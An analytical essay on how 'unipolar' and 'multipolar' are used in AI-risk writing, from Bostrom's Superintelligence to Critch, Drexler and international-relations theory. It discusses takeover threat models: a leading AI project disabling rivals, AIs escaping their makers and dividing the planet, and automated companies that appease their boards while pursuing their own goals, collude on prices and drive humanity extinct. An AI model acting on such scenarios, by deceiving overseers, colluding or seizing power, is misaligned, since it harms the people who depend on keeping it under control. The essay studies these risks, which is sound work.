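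Other people called Hanson's world multipolar. By early 2015, readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were using the word for an economy of ems and citing Hanson as the leading advocate of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. They took the term from Bostrom, whose chapter on multipolar scenarios had reworked Hanson's economy.

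## Unipolar and multipolar outcomes in Superintelligence

By 2006 Bostrom had the word "singleton" for a world under one supreme agency, but he mostly described the alternative as the absence of a singleton. In *Superintelligence*, he called the two futures the unipolar outcome and the multipolar outcome. He explains these names in chapter 11. In chapter 5, he argues about which outcome to expect, asking whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future.

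### A six-month lead

A project with a decisive strategic advantage has a large enough lead to achieve "complete world domination", but it might not use that lead. Bostrom therefore asks separately whether any project would get such an advantage and whether it would then form a singleton.

Whether any project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends mostly on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts hours or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to see how long head starts usually are. The loser trailed by roughly 49 months with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles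 and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. These gaps are all longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

The outcome of a takeoff lasting about a year is harder to predict. In Bostrom's example, one project starts its takeoff six months before the next. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", after which the AI does more to improve itself than outsiders do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence.

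| Month | Leading project | Following project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human level | Not yet at human level |
| 6 | Three months before the crossover | Human level |
| 9 | Crossover | Six months before the crossover |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Three months before the crossover |
| 15 | Has had three months to act | Crossover |

Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader finishes while its rival still depends on human engineers, and it can use the next three months to disable the rival for good. The outcome depends on whether the head start is longer than the last, explosive stretch, not the whole takeoff. If the last stretch took eight months instead of three, the follower would pass the crossover two months before the leader finished. With a three-month stretch, five of the six historical gaps would have been long enough, the exception being the race to put a person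 in space.

Followers usually catch up by copying the leader. Bostrom thought this might stop working once a follower fell too far behind. An AI also has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe, though he admitted in an endnote that a seed AI might be especially easy to steal, since a thief could carry it out on a memory stick.

Katja Grace ran a weekly online reading group on the book in 2014 and 2015, and her post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), drew some good objections. One reader asked why a rival that could watch the leader closely would need months to switch approaches when it could run the leader's code. In a guest contribution to the post, Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold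 jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the comments that even this jump would give the team only a modest fraction of world output.

Another reader replied that a project doesn't have to outproduce everybody. It might steal, or control only the part of the economy that matters most, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so other people were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world. But he agreed that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most people.

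Much therefore depends on the three-month stretch, which Bostrom's example assumes. Hanson still doubted that anything would produce such a jump. In a passage that Grace quoted, he wrote that as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. Another member of the group cited Hanson's review of the book, "I Still Don't Get Foom", when arguing that Bostrom underestimated how much an AI has to learn. In this reader's example, a hedge fund has an AI that excels at hacking and trading, but investigators would notice the fund's profits long before the AI learned to manage politicians and generals.

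Grace made a different point, which would apply even after a fast takeoff. The copies of one program might together be far more capable than humanity, but if thousands of customers each directed their own copies, nobody would have a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's argument therefore holds only if the leading project keeps its AI to itself or the AI acts as one agent wherever it runs.

### Would the winner take over?

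Bostrom thought the United States could in theory have used its early monopoly on atomic bombs to create a singleton. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed the milder Baruch plan in 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the great powers would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other side could easily outvote him.

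Bostrom listed the things that hold people back in such a position and asked whether they would hold back an AI. Most people value each extra bit of something less than the last, so a state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. An AI might value the last acre as highly as the first, in which case it would accept the gamble at any chance above 10 percent. People also settle for enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the reward, and an AI need not do either. They also hesitate because revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries, whereas a superintelligence might be better at predicting what would happen.

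Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the other fifteen. All of them therefore have some reason to leave the rules alone, but an AI that is a single agent has no fellow conspirators to worry about.

This is Bostrom's best reason, because it applies whatever the AI wants. The points about appetite and scruples show only that an AI could lack human restraint, but its designers might give it some. Bostrom acknowledged in an endnote that a group of people controlling the AI may have the conspirators' problem too.

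Bostrom's last consideration is the harm done in taking power, which applies to governments as much as to machines. Conquering the world with atomic bombs would have been monstrous even for a country that was sure to win. But a country with a large enough lead might disarm everybody else at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms. Bostrom wasn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection to this if the aim was a fair and representative world government. So an AI may well be more likely than a government to use a small decisive advantage, but the difference shrinks as the advantage grows.

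### How Bostrom introduced the pair

At the end of chapter 5, Bostrom mentions "alternative multipolar scenarios" without saying what they are. He explains "unipolar" and "multipolar" in passing on the first page of chapter 11. In a unipolar outcome, a single superintelligence gets a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to establish a singleton. A multipolar outcome is "a post-transition society with multiple competing superintelligent agencies". The transition is the arrival of machine superintelligence.

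Bostrom attaches no note to "unipolar" or "multipolar" and cites no source for them. He doesn't mention the study of international relations, where a unipolar system has a single great power that may be far from ruling other states. He seems to have assumed that readers would understand the words without help.

These glosses serve as loose definitions. Near the end of the chapter, Bostrom glosses "unipolar outcome" again, as one in which a singleton arises before or during the machine intelligence revolution. If nations formed a world government by treaty a year before anyone built a superintelligence, the outcome would be unipolar by the later gloss but not by the earlier one, because no superintelligence would have won.

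Bostrom also doesn't keep strictly to the "superintelligent" condition, since much of the chapter is about an economy of cheap digital workers, many of them emulations with roughly human minds. The reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 17*, from January 2015, gives a looser definition that fits the chapter better. Like the LessWrong wiki entry, it requires only that no single agent take over.

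Under either of Bostrom's definitions, a world with several powers at the end of the transition has had a multipolar outcome, even if a singleton forms ten years later. The term describes only how things stand when the transition ends.

Bostrom may have added the chapter on multipolar scenarios fairly late. What looks like an early list of contents on one of his publisher's websites doesn't include it, and has "Acquiring Values" as the eleventh chapter. A list on another of the publisher's sites includes it, but the last chapter is still called "Nut-Cutting Time". The multipolar chapter is one of fifteen in the printed book, but *Superintelligence 17* warned readers not to take this small share as a sign that most people in the field expected a singleton.

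### Horses and shareholders

Bostrom wrote about multipolar outcomes for two reasons. Such an outcome might happen without anyone planning it. Somebody might also aim for one, hoping that several superintelligences would keep each other in check and so solve the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want.

Bostrom began with a model he credited to Hanson, in which regulation is light, property is secure, and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly. Employers can copy digital workers, so wages fall to about what a machine costs to run. Humans keep only the jobs for which customers prefer a human, as some people now pay extra for handmade goods.

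Bostrom compared human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, so people wanted more of them. Cars and tractors then replaced the horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and many of the surplus animals went to the meatpackers. The number later recovered to almost 10 million, because richer Americans could afford to ride for fun.

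*Superintelligence 17* quoted a dissenter, the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected smart machines to keep complementing people. He thought a doctor might become more of a friend and motivational coach, paid by wealthy patients who worked with the machines. But once a machine can do everything the doctor does, including the coaching, it is hard to see why she would earn more than the machine costs. Cowen's forecast then depends on patients preferring a human, the same kind of preference Bostrom allowed for.

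Unlike horses, people can own capital. Its owners have long received about 30 percent of the world's income, and workers the rest. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners. If world output also rose from 100 to 1,000, their income would rise from 30 to almost 1,000, and someone with a small pension fund might become very rich. People with nothing invested would need charity or state support. Not all of them would be people we now consider poor, since about 30 percent of Danes and Swedes report debts larger than their assets. Bostrom thought one country could support everyone on Earth with no larger a share of its income than many countries now give in foreign aid.

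Machines might also invest better than people and gradually come to own almost everything. This could still leave people well off. If human holdings doubled every year while machine holdings tripled, people who started with half of all wealth would have less than 2 percent of it after ten years, but they would be about a thousand times richer. For that to last, property has to stay secure, and Bostrom was less confident than Hanson that it would. Machines that found a way to transfer wealth to themselves might do it before slower human owners could react.

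The number of owners might grow as well. For most of history, population grew until the average family could barely raise two children, the limit Thomas Malthus described. Bostrom saw the last two centuries as an exception to this pattern that would end if groups with high fertility kept growing. Digital minds would end it sooner, because their population might double in minutes and soon fill all the available hardware.

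Bostrom imagined clans with different habits. Some spend what they have and sink into poverty. Others invest but reproduce without limit, until their members can barely survive. The prudent ones have fewer offspring than they can afford and get richer. If a government takes from the prudent clans to support everyone else's offspring, all the clans move toward bare subsistence together. Redistribution that saves unemployed people in the short run could therefore impoverish everybody in the long run, unless the government also controls reproduction.

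One member of the reading group hoped that settlers could stay ahead of the limit by spreading through space. Another answered that the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and two-thousandth year of expansion, that volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every 25 years would grow about a trillionfold.

### Work without workers

Hanson's ems accept low wages because they would rather exist than not. Bostrom found this less reassuring, because investors can choose which workers to copy. They will choose compliant ones, perhaps even ones who return any surplus pay to their employer. In the extreme case, it hardly matters whether the workers are free or slaves, since both get only their running costs. Many might live for a single day, since employers could replace tired workers with rested copies, as Shulman had suggested.

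The emulations might still be happy. Most people today say they are happy, but Bostrom didn't think surveys of them were much of a guide, because employers could adjust an emulation's mood directly and would pick the most productive one. The economy could be close to paradise if eager workers do best, but horrible if anxious ones make fewer mistakes. To illustrate the horrible case, he asked readers to imagine running on a steep treadmill with no break until their death 49 years later. He didn't claim to know which outcome was more likely.

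Hanson had long accepted that better AI might end the age of emulations. Bostrom was more worried about what would be left afterward. Emulations might outsource parts of their thinking. Few would learn arithmetic if a specialist company could do all their sums, and others might pay for help with conversation or personal decisions. Those who insisted on thinking for themselves would lose ground, like the hobbyists in Bostrom's 2002 argument. The eventual result might be an enormously productive economy in which nobody was conscious, which Bostrom called a "Disneyland without children".

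Bostrom argued that competition among digital minds might not preserve music, humour and play, even though evolution produced them. He said that animals play mainly to learn skills, which one AI could copy from another. Many of our other pleasures may have begun as ways of showing off health or status. Digital minds wouldn't need courtship to reproduce, and an auditor could verify their qualities by inspecting their code, which would be more efficient than relying on displays such as song.

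A reader quoted in *Superintelligence 17* asked why men don't already court women with an app in which an accounting firm vouches for their wealth and fitness. Others answered that the first man to try it would look strange, and that a taste for expensive things shows culture as well as money. These answers suggest that people might keep showing off even if audits were cheap. They are weaker reasons to expect the same of machines, which could start without our customs.

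Bostrom wanted somebody to be able to step in if things went badly. As one reader pointed out, it is hard to see who could do that in a world of competitors. Anyone who could overrule all of them would come close to being a singleton.

### Singletons that come later

Bostrom's biggest disagreement with Hanson was over whether the economy Hanson described would end up under one ruler. Bostrom saw several reasons why it might, while Hanson saw none.

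The powers that survive the arrival of superintelligence might face a second transition, another technological jump large and steep enough to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. For example, emulations might invent a self-improving AI. One power might lead another by three days, a gap too small to matter in the first transition. But if their researchers now work a thousand times faster than people, three days equal about eight years of human research, and the leader might finish the new technology before its rival comes close.

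Bostrom pointed out that this effect would disappear if ideas also spread a thousand times faster. The second jump has to be quick compared with everything else happening by then, not just by our standards.

He also thought a power might be more willing to use its advantage at this stage because it would have superintelligent advice. Like Shulman's superorganisms, it would also be harder to deter if it could restore its dead from stored copies.

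Organizations might also grow until one of them covered the world. Bostrom took this idea partly from Shulman's superorganisms, but he thought their members only had to share a goal, not be copies of one person. Big firms and states waste a lot of effort supervising people with their own interests, which limits how large they can usefully get. If engineers could choose the motives of digital workers, that limit might disappear. Bostrom acknowledged that the same changes might instead break large organizations up. He thought this added uncertainty was a reason to take a singleton more seriously, but it applies equally to fragmentation.

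The powers might also unite by agreement, which could bring many of the benefits that Bostrom had earlier expected from a good singleton. He asked why states today forgo so many such gains, and whether superintelligence would remove each obstacle.

States that sign a treaty have to detect cheating. A weapons programme inside a computer leaves little for an inspector to find. A reliable lie detector would help, but a president could order a secret programme, have the memory of the order erased, and then pass the test without lying. States might prevent this by agreeing to regular tests of whether their officials intend to cheat on any present or future treaty. The tests would have to start before anyone had given such an order.

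The members of a treaty may also have to punish cheating. Threatening to leave the treaty would not deter a member that could win everything with a single violation. The members could jointly design an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them. Bostrom recognized that such an agency would in effect be a singleton. But its founders might be superintelligent, which would make them more likely than people today to design a trustworthy one.

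The parties to a deal in a multipolar world also have to divide the gains. Two people who can make a dollar together will make nothing if each insists on sixty cents. Machines may be able to make binding commitments that people can't. A machine that provably committed to rejecting any share below 99 percent would leave the others to choose between 1 percent and nothing. The others could protect themselves by committing beforehand to refuse unfair offers, so whoever commits first has the advantage. If two machines each commit to taking more than half, they will reach no deal and may go to war. Bostrom hoped that a shared idea of fairness would give them an obvious division to agree on.

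Bostrom saw no clear reason why bargaining should delay an agreement for long, if the powers were going to reach one. If they weren't, they might fight, and either one side would win and form a singleton or the conflict would never end.

### Safety in numbers

Put together, chapter 11 is an argument against relying on plurality for safety:

1. If nobody knows how to control one superintelligence, nobody knows how to control several.
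2. Competition among them may destroy much of what people value, even if they keep the peace.
3. They may also fail to keep the peace.
4. One of them may later win everything, or they may merge.

Bostrom's premises support his conclusion that a multipolar world, even a stable one, "would not guarantee an attractive outcome". Anyone who hopes that rival machines will protect people has to explain why the machines wouldn't make a deal with one another and leave people out.

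Bostrom went a little further when he wrote that adding coordination problems to an unsolved control problem might only make matters worse. To support that claim, he would need to compare unipolar and multipolar outcomes, which the chapter doesn't really do. A single failure of control is final if there is only one superintelligence, but if there are five, some may still work for their owners and have reason to resist the one that doesn't.

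The second and fourth premises also partly conflict. Competition would have little time to wear away music and friendship if a singleton formed within a few years, and if competition lasted for centuries, plurality would have proved more durable than Bostrom suggested. Either outcome could be bad, but by Bostrom's own account a late singleton would have an advantage, since abler founders would design it. Whether people would benefit depends on whether they still had a say when it formed.

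His choice between agreement, victory and endless conflict also leaves out the uneasy peace in which rival powers have often lived. The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades deterring each other, signing limited treaties and disagreeing about nearly everything else. Superintelligent powers might find that harder to keep up, especially if there were a second transition. But Bostrom wasn't sure that they could monitor one another more easily than states do now, and if they can't, such a peace among several of them could last a long time.

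## Three later meanings of "multipolar"

After 2014, "multipolar" came to have three meanings. It can refer to several superintelligences (Bostrom's meaning), several states or companies that own AI, or a competitive process that nobody controls. We can call these "rival machines", "rival owners" and "runaway competition". The three situations often occur together, which makes it easy to switch between the meanings, but each can also occur alone.

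*The polarity problem* uses "multipolar" for a world with several rival AIs. Its poles are AGIs (artificial general intelligences), which it defines as strategic and power-seeking and expects to become superintelligent if they survive. Suppose two AIs escape from the company that built them, seize the planet and divide it under a treaty that neither can break. That world is multipolar in this sense, even though the treaty has ended the competition and there are no rival owners, since no state or company has any power left. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) also treats AI systems as the competitors, and argues that domination by a single system isn't certain.

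Suppose that the United States, China and India each own AI that designs excellent weapons but follows orders and has no aims of its own. The three governments have agreed to limit their spending on it, and they keep to the agreement. In this case there are rival owners, but there is no superintelligence and the competition is under control.

Runaway competition could occur on its own among ten thousand small haulage firms that use ordinary software to plan their routes. The software cuts the drivers' rest to the legal minimum. Most of the owners dislike this, but any firm that restored the longer breaks would lose its customers. None of the firms is a great power, and the software is far from superintelligent.

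LessWrong's loose definition fits all three cases, since no single agent takes over in any of them. So the site's tag for multipolar scenarios covers both a post about misaligned AGIs that ally against humans and a post about competition among automated companies.

### The multipolar trap

The use of "multipolar" for runaway competition goes back to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. Alexander (2014) asked who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. He took his answer, "Moloch", from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and illustrated it with fourteen examples of what he called multipolar traps.

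In a typical trap, people compete for one thing and somebody finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest have to copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up.

In one of Alexander's examples, rats live on an island with plenty of food and spend their time making art. They multiply until there are ten thousand and food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it soon dies out.

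Other examples include arms races, garment makers who can't afford to raise wages, and cancer, in which a cell that puts its resources into copying itself outgrows its neighbours. Only the idea of several competitors with nobody in charge remains from the original metaphor.

Alexander probably coined the phrase "multipolar trap". Second Renaissance's online lexicon entry *Multipolar trap* traces it to his essay "as far as we can tell". He didn't define the phrase or explain where it came from. He also discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the essay, so he may have borrowed the adjective from that book.

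The complaint in the lexicon entry is that a multipolar trap is only a new name for a collective action problem, in which everybody would gain from cooperating but each does better by not doing so. That is true of most of the examples. The rats are a little different, because their outcome is partly due to selection. Art can vanish without anybody deciding to abandon it, as long as the artists leave fewer descendants. This is close to Bostrom's older worry about hobbyists.

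Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and suggests that things would look much better at 95 percent. A little unselfishness can break some traps. One reader pointed out that scientists could raise standards in their field by praising colleagues who are stricter than average, which requires little sacrifice and no general agreement. But a little unselfishness helps less against selection, since rats who are 5 percent unselfish may be the next to die out.

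Alexander's remedy was a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to stop the competition everywhere. That would be a singleton, so his "multipolar", like Bostrom's, is still the opposite of "singleton".

### Critch's automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post of 31 March 2021, the researcher Andrew Critch extended the idea of runaway competition to human extinction. He set out to describe disasters not caused by any single person, company or machine.

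The main story begins when researchers publish a method for combining language and planning. Competing firms use it to sell software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, including settling staff disputes, and companies that don't adopt it start to fall behind.

The most automated companies make deals faster and increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, buildings and power, while others use robots to make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of the companies develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

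Each company now roughly maximizes production in its industry, though its real goals are encoded in trained parameters that nobody understands. Human banks are too slow for it, so it switches to digital currencies, and auditors lose track of what it is doing. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to take the companies to court under antitrust law, which focuses on harm to consumers. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

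By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes the details in two versions that end the same way. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the other, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries have to relax their rules or decline.

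He also describes a "flash war" between two countries that threaten each other with annihilation if their detection systems report an attack. One system malfunctions and everybody dies, whether it launches the weapons itself or falsely reports an attack to officers who have orders to retaliate.

### Why blame the process?

Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, he catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Anyone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert that person alone.

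In the production web, the pressure to produce corrects for any company that holds back. If one company keeps its human managers, competitors take its customers and automation continues. Shutting down or repairing one company's software would therefore not prevent the disaster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea and posts as tkgilbert, explained that market structure and roles such as producer and consumer account for the result better than the choices of particular firms.

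Critch thought that agents bore some of the blame and that work on individual systems had some use. He regarded the two descriptions as compatible, like chemistry and biology, and wanted people to try both giving each system strong preferences against pushing humans aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

The variations illustrate his claim but can't test it, because he wrote all the endings. Whether real competition would be as robust depends on what the companies' software would do when it predicted trouble.

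In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano asked how shareholders could lose everything if the software was aligned, meaning that it tried to do what they wanted. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the web and produce as much as it could, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as other companies worked to secure electricity. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would explain the danger to the board. Another reader asked why such systems wouldn't develop the methods of cooperation that Critch wanted people to work on.

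Critch answered that the board would already have told the software to stop checking in. Checking in slows a company down, so each board gives its software more freedom while wishing the other boards would stop. Christiano replied that software that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want is simply misaligned.

He also returned to his older argument that people can spend a little on what they value and still compete. In his example, most people save 99 percent of their income and one person saves 95 percent. He estimated that she would lose about half her share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, she would lose only about a third, which strengthens his point.

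Carl Shulman added that governments could step in. The United States, its allies and China controlled a large part of the world economy, and they had regulated companies and invaded countries over much less than the threat of extinction. If their AI advisers just didn't lie about what was coming, a handful of governments could agree to stop it. Shulman thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

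Honest advisers also have to be competent. Another participant imagined military AIs that sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats because they misjudge how the other side will respond. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so bad at forecasting.

Christiano and Shulman have the better argument about the production web, a scenario that requires a great many capable systems to either miss an approaching disaster or fail to warn anyone. But Shulman also wrote that competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, so competition matters on his account too. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether it is easier to build better systems or to relieve the pressure on the people who deploy them.

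Critch's post also uses all three meanings of "multipolar". He introduces multipolar scenarios as ones with "multiple AI-enabled superpowers", which sounds like rival owners. The production web has no superpowers, only companies in nearly every industry, and he blames the competition among them. In a faster version, machines become the rivals. Programs that began by trading a digital currency end up covering the Earth with factories, and three of them divide the planet into sectors to avoid a conflict.

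In a comment under the post, Critch put the chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a unipolar takeover at most about 3 percent. The larger figure is his estimate for runaway competition, not for every world with several powers.

### Four scenarios instead of two

Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, had already divided the possibilities more finely in 2018. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), the English translation of that work, separates four scenarios by what might keep one machine from winning.

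| Scenario | What keeps one machine from winning | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Nothing | One machine has an answer to every move its opponents could make |
| Multipolar | Treaties, politics or the machines' dealings with one another | Several powerful machines, one of which might still win later |
| Ecosystem | Technical limits on how far machines can improve | Many machines that depend on one another, and that people can't do without |
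| Upper bound | Machines never learn to work without human instructions | People keep using machines as tools |

The scheme's useful distinction is between a multipolar world, where several powers hold one another back, and an ecosystem, where no single power could win even if it tried. It is useful because a treaty that stops anyone from building a singleton can collapse, unlike a technical limit.

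Takahashi gave several reasons to expect limits. Prediction gets harder very quickly as a problem grows. If looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing, a machine with a thousand times its rival's computing power can look only three steps further. Distance also causes delays. A signal travelling along the Earth's surface at the speed of light takes about 0.13 seconds to reach the far side and return, longer than the roughly 0.1 seconds a human brain takes to respond. A machine spread over the planet would have to react locally or be slow, and copies of it in different places would need time to agree.

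He didn't think these limits ruled out a singleton, because a machine might get a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before the others caught up. But he assumed from the start that technology spreads and that imbalances of power eventually even out, and these two points were much of what Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about.

The scheme's categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. Takahashi acknowledged that his multipolar scenario could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences, and that the two scenarios differ only in whether one superintelligence could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Two worlds with the same machines doing the same things might therefore belong in different categories, and the people living in them might not know which category applied to their world.

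### Drexler's services

Takahashi still counted machines as agents. Eric Drexler, whose "leading force" was a forerunner of the decisive strategic advantage, questioned that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could be many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some would develop new services, so AI could improve AI without any one system rewriting itself.

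For example, a company developing a drug might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to criticize the trial plan. Together, the services might outperform any human team. None of them needs to have the drug's success as a goal or to make long-term plans. Drexler agreed that people could also build unified agents but denied that they had to do so to get the benefits of superintelligent work.

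If he is right, a world can have superintelligent abilities without superintelligent agents. "Unipolar" and "multipolar" would then describe only the owners of the AI services. One government might control all the services, or a thousand companies might share them.

The usual reply is that people will want the services joined together. A company that waits for a human to approve every step will be slower than one that lets its software run the whole project. Critch's production web begins this way, when managers who use tools for advice soon let them manage. Drexler shows that unified agents aren't technically necessary, but competitors may still use them.

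### The meanings in recent work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote mainly about rival owners of AI. They expected states to deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They thought a state might fear that a rival would use its AI to dominate everyone else, or that it would lose control of the AI. In the second case the danger comes from the AI itself, and once it has escaped, threatening its former owner's data centres may achieve nothing.

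Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divided the failures of interacting machines into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, for example, would be colluding. The machines don't have to be superintelligent or powerful enough to count as great powers, so the subject is broader than Bostrom's. Hammond and colleagues also listed selection pressures among the causes, which brings in runaway competition. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, had argued more narrowly that several AI systems might fail catastrophically to reach a bargain even if each was aligned.

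*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about runaway competition. Governments and companies serve people partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and any country or company that holds back from using AI risks falling behind. People could lose their influence this way without any machine rebelling or any state conquering the others.

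*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes that this would go so smoothly. It argues that societies have often escaped technological traps through self-correcting mechanisms, though it warns of survivorship bias, since we hear less about the societies that didn't escape. Disempowerment might continue for years and then end in a sudden revolt. The same could happen to the production web. In the version where the banks keep up, governments leave the companies alone because stopping them would mean a civil war, but people losing their farmland and drinking water might decide to fight one.

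## What counts as a pole, among states and in AI writing

Scholars of international relations had been counting great powers for decades before Bostrom used "unipolar" and "multipolar". Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the standard account of how to count them.

Waltz began with how the units of a political system relate to one another. In a hierarchy, some units have the authority to command others, as a cabinet commands its ministries. In anarchy, no unit has authority over the rest. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, and states without a common ruler may trade and keep the peace for decades. But a state in danger can't count on anyone to rescue it, so it has to provide for its own safety. Every state keeps its own army, courts and tax collectors, and states differ more in how much they can do than in what they do.

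Waltz ranked states by their capabilities, which included population and territory, natural resources, economic and military strength, and the stability and competence of the government. A pole is a state in the top rank on these capabilities combined, and polarity is the number of poles. A system is unipolar with one pole, bipolar with two, and multipolar with three or more, and it is anarchic in every case.

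Waltz thought counting poles was about as hard as naming the major firms in an industry dominated by a few. In 1910 there were eight poles: Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States. By his count, there had never been fewer than five before 1945. The Second World War left only the United States and the Soviet Union in the top rank, which made the system bipolar.

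The usual example of a unipolar system is the world just after the Cold War. In *The Unipolar Moment*, Krauthammer (1990) argued that only the United States had the means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to join, anywhere in the world. In his view, Britain and France had some military and diplomatic weight, and the Soviet Union was in rapid decline. Many commentators expected Japan, Germany and perhaps a united Europe to become new great powers, but Krauthammer answered that wealth alone doesn't make a great power. He noted that Germany and Japan had "generally hidden under the table" since Iraq invaded Kuwait.

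### One pole is not one ruler

In Krauthammer's account, the United States was a pole without a rival, but it had neither the control nor the security of a singleton. He described American secretaries of state and treasury flying around the world "rattling tin cups" to pay for the deployment in the Persian Gulf, which they wouldn't have had to do if their government could tax the world.

The United States couldn't prevent every threat either. Krauthammer most feared what he called Weapon States, small and aggressive countries that would soon be able to threaten distant powers with missiles and weapons of mass destruction. He also expected other great powers to equal the United States in "another generation or so". A singleton by Bostrom's definition could stop them from catching up.

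The nearest match to a singleton in international relations is a world state of the kind Wendt predicted, which would replace anarchy with hierarchy. Waltz's count doesn't apply to such a world, because it has no independent powers to rank. The world of 1990 would be multipolar in AI writing, since several governments held power and none controlled the rest. The table compares the two vocabularies. The last column applies to a world where superintelligence has already arrived.

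| World | In international relations | In AI risk writing |
|---|---|---|
| One government rules everyone | Hierarchy, with no poles to count | Unipolar |
| One state outranks the others, which stay independent | Unipolar | Multipolar |
| Two great powers | Bipolar | Multipolar |
| Five great powers | Multipolar | Multipolar |
| Billions of emulations trade under law | No poles among the emulations | Multipolar |

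The vocabularies agree only about the world with five great powers.

The missing word "bipolar" is easy to overlook, because most AI writing is about whether there will be one winner. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that question with a model of two machines. Let *T* be the time each machine needs to get ready to act, *L* the second machine's lag behind the first, *A* the time it takes to prepare and carry out an attack, and *D* the time it takes to prepare a defence. The first machine can attack at time *T + A*. The second can be safe at *L + T + D*. *T* appears on both sides and cancels, so the first machine wins outright if

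*A < L + D*

If one machine needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a second machine starts 15 days later but needs only 3 days to prepare a defence, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this outcome multipolar, though it involves exactly two powers.

Scholars of international relations distinguish a world with two powers from one with three because three powers can form an alliance of two against one. The difference may matter for people, too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that humanity could keep some influence among superintelligences by joining a coalition, as small states do today. People might have several possible coalitions to join if there were five superintelligences, but with only two, they could at most tip the balance, and only if they could offer something that either one needed.

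Hanson's economy of emulations has even less to do with Waltz's poles. If billions of emulations work under laws that somebody enforces, they don't live in anarchy, and no single emulation is among the most powerful actors. If several governments enforce the laws, those governments may be poles. When Waltz compared states to firms, he meant a few large firms that must each watch what the others do, whereas an emulated lawyer who competes with a hundred thousand others accepts the going wage. A copy clan with its own army could become a pole, but the emulations would then no longer live in the orderly market that Hanson described.

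### Did Bostrom borrow the words?

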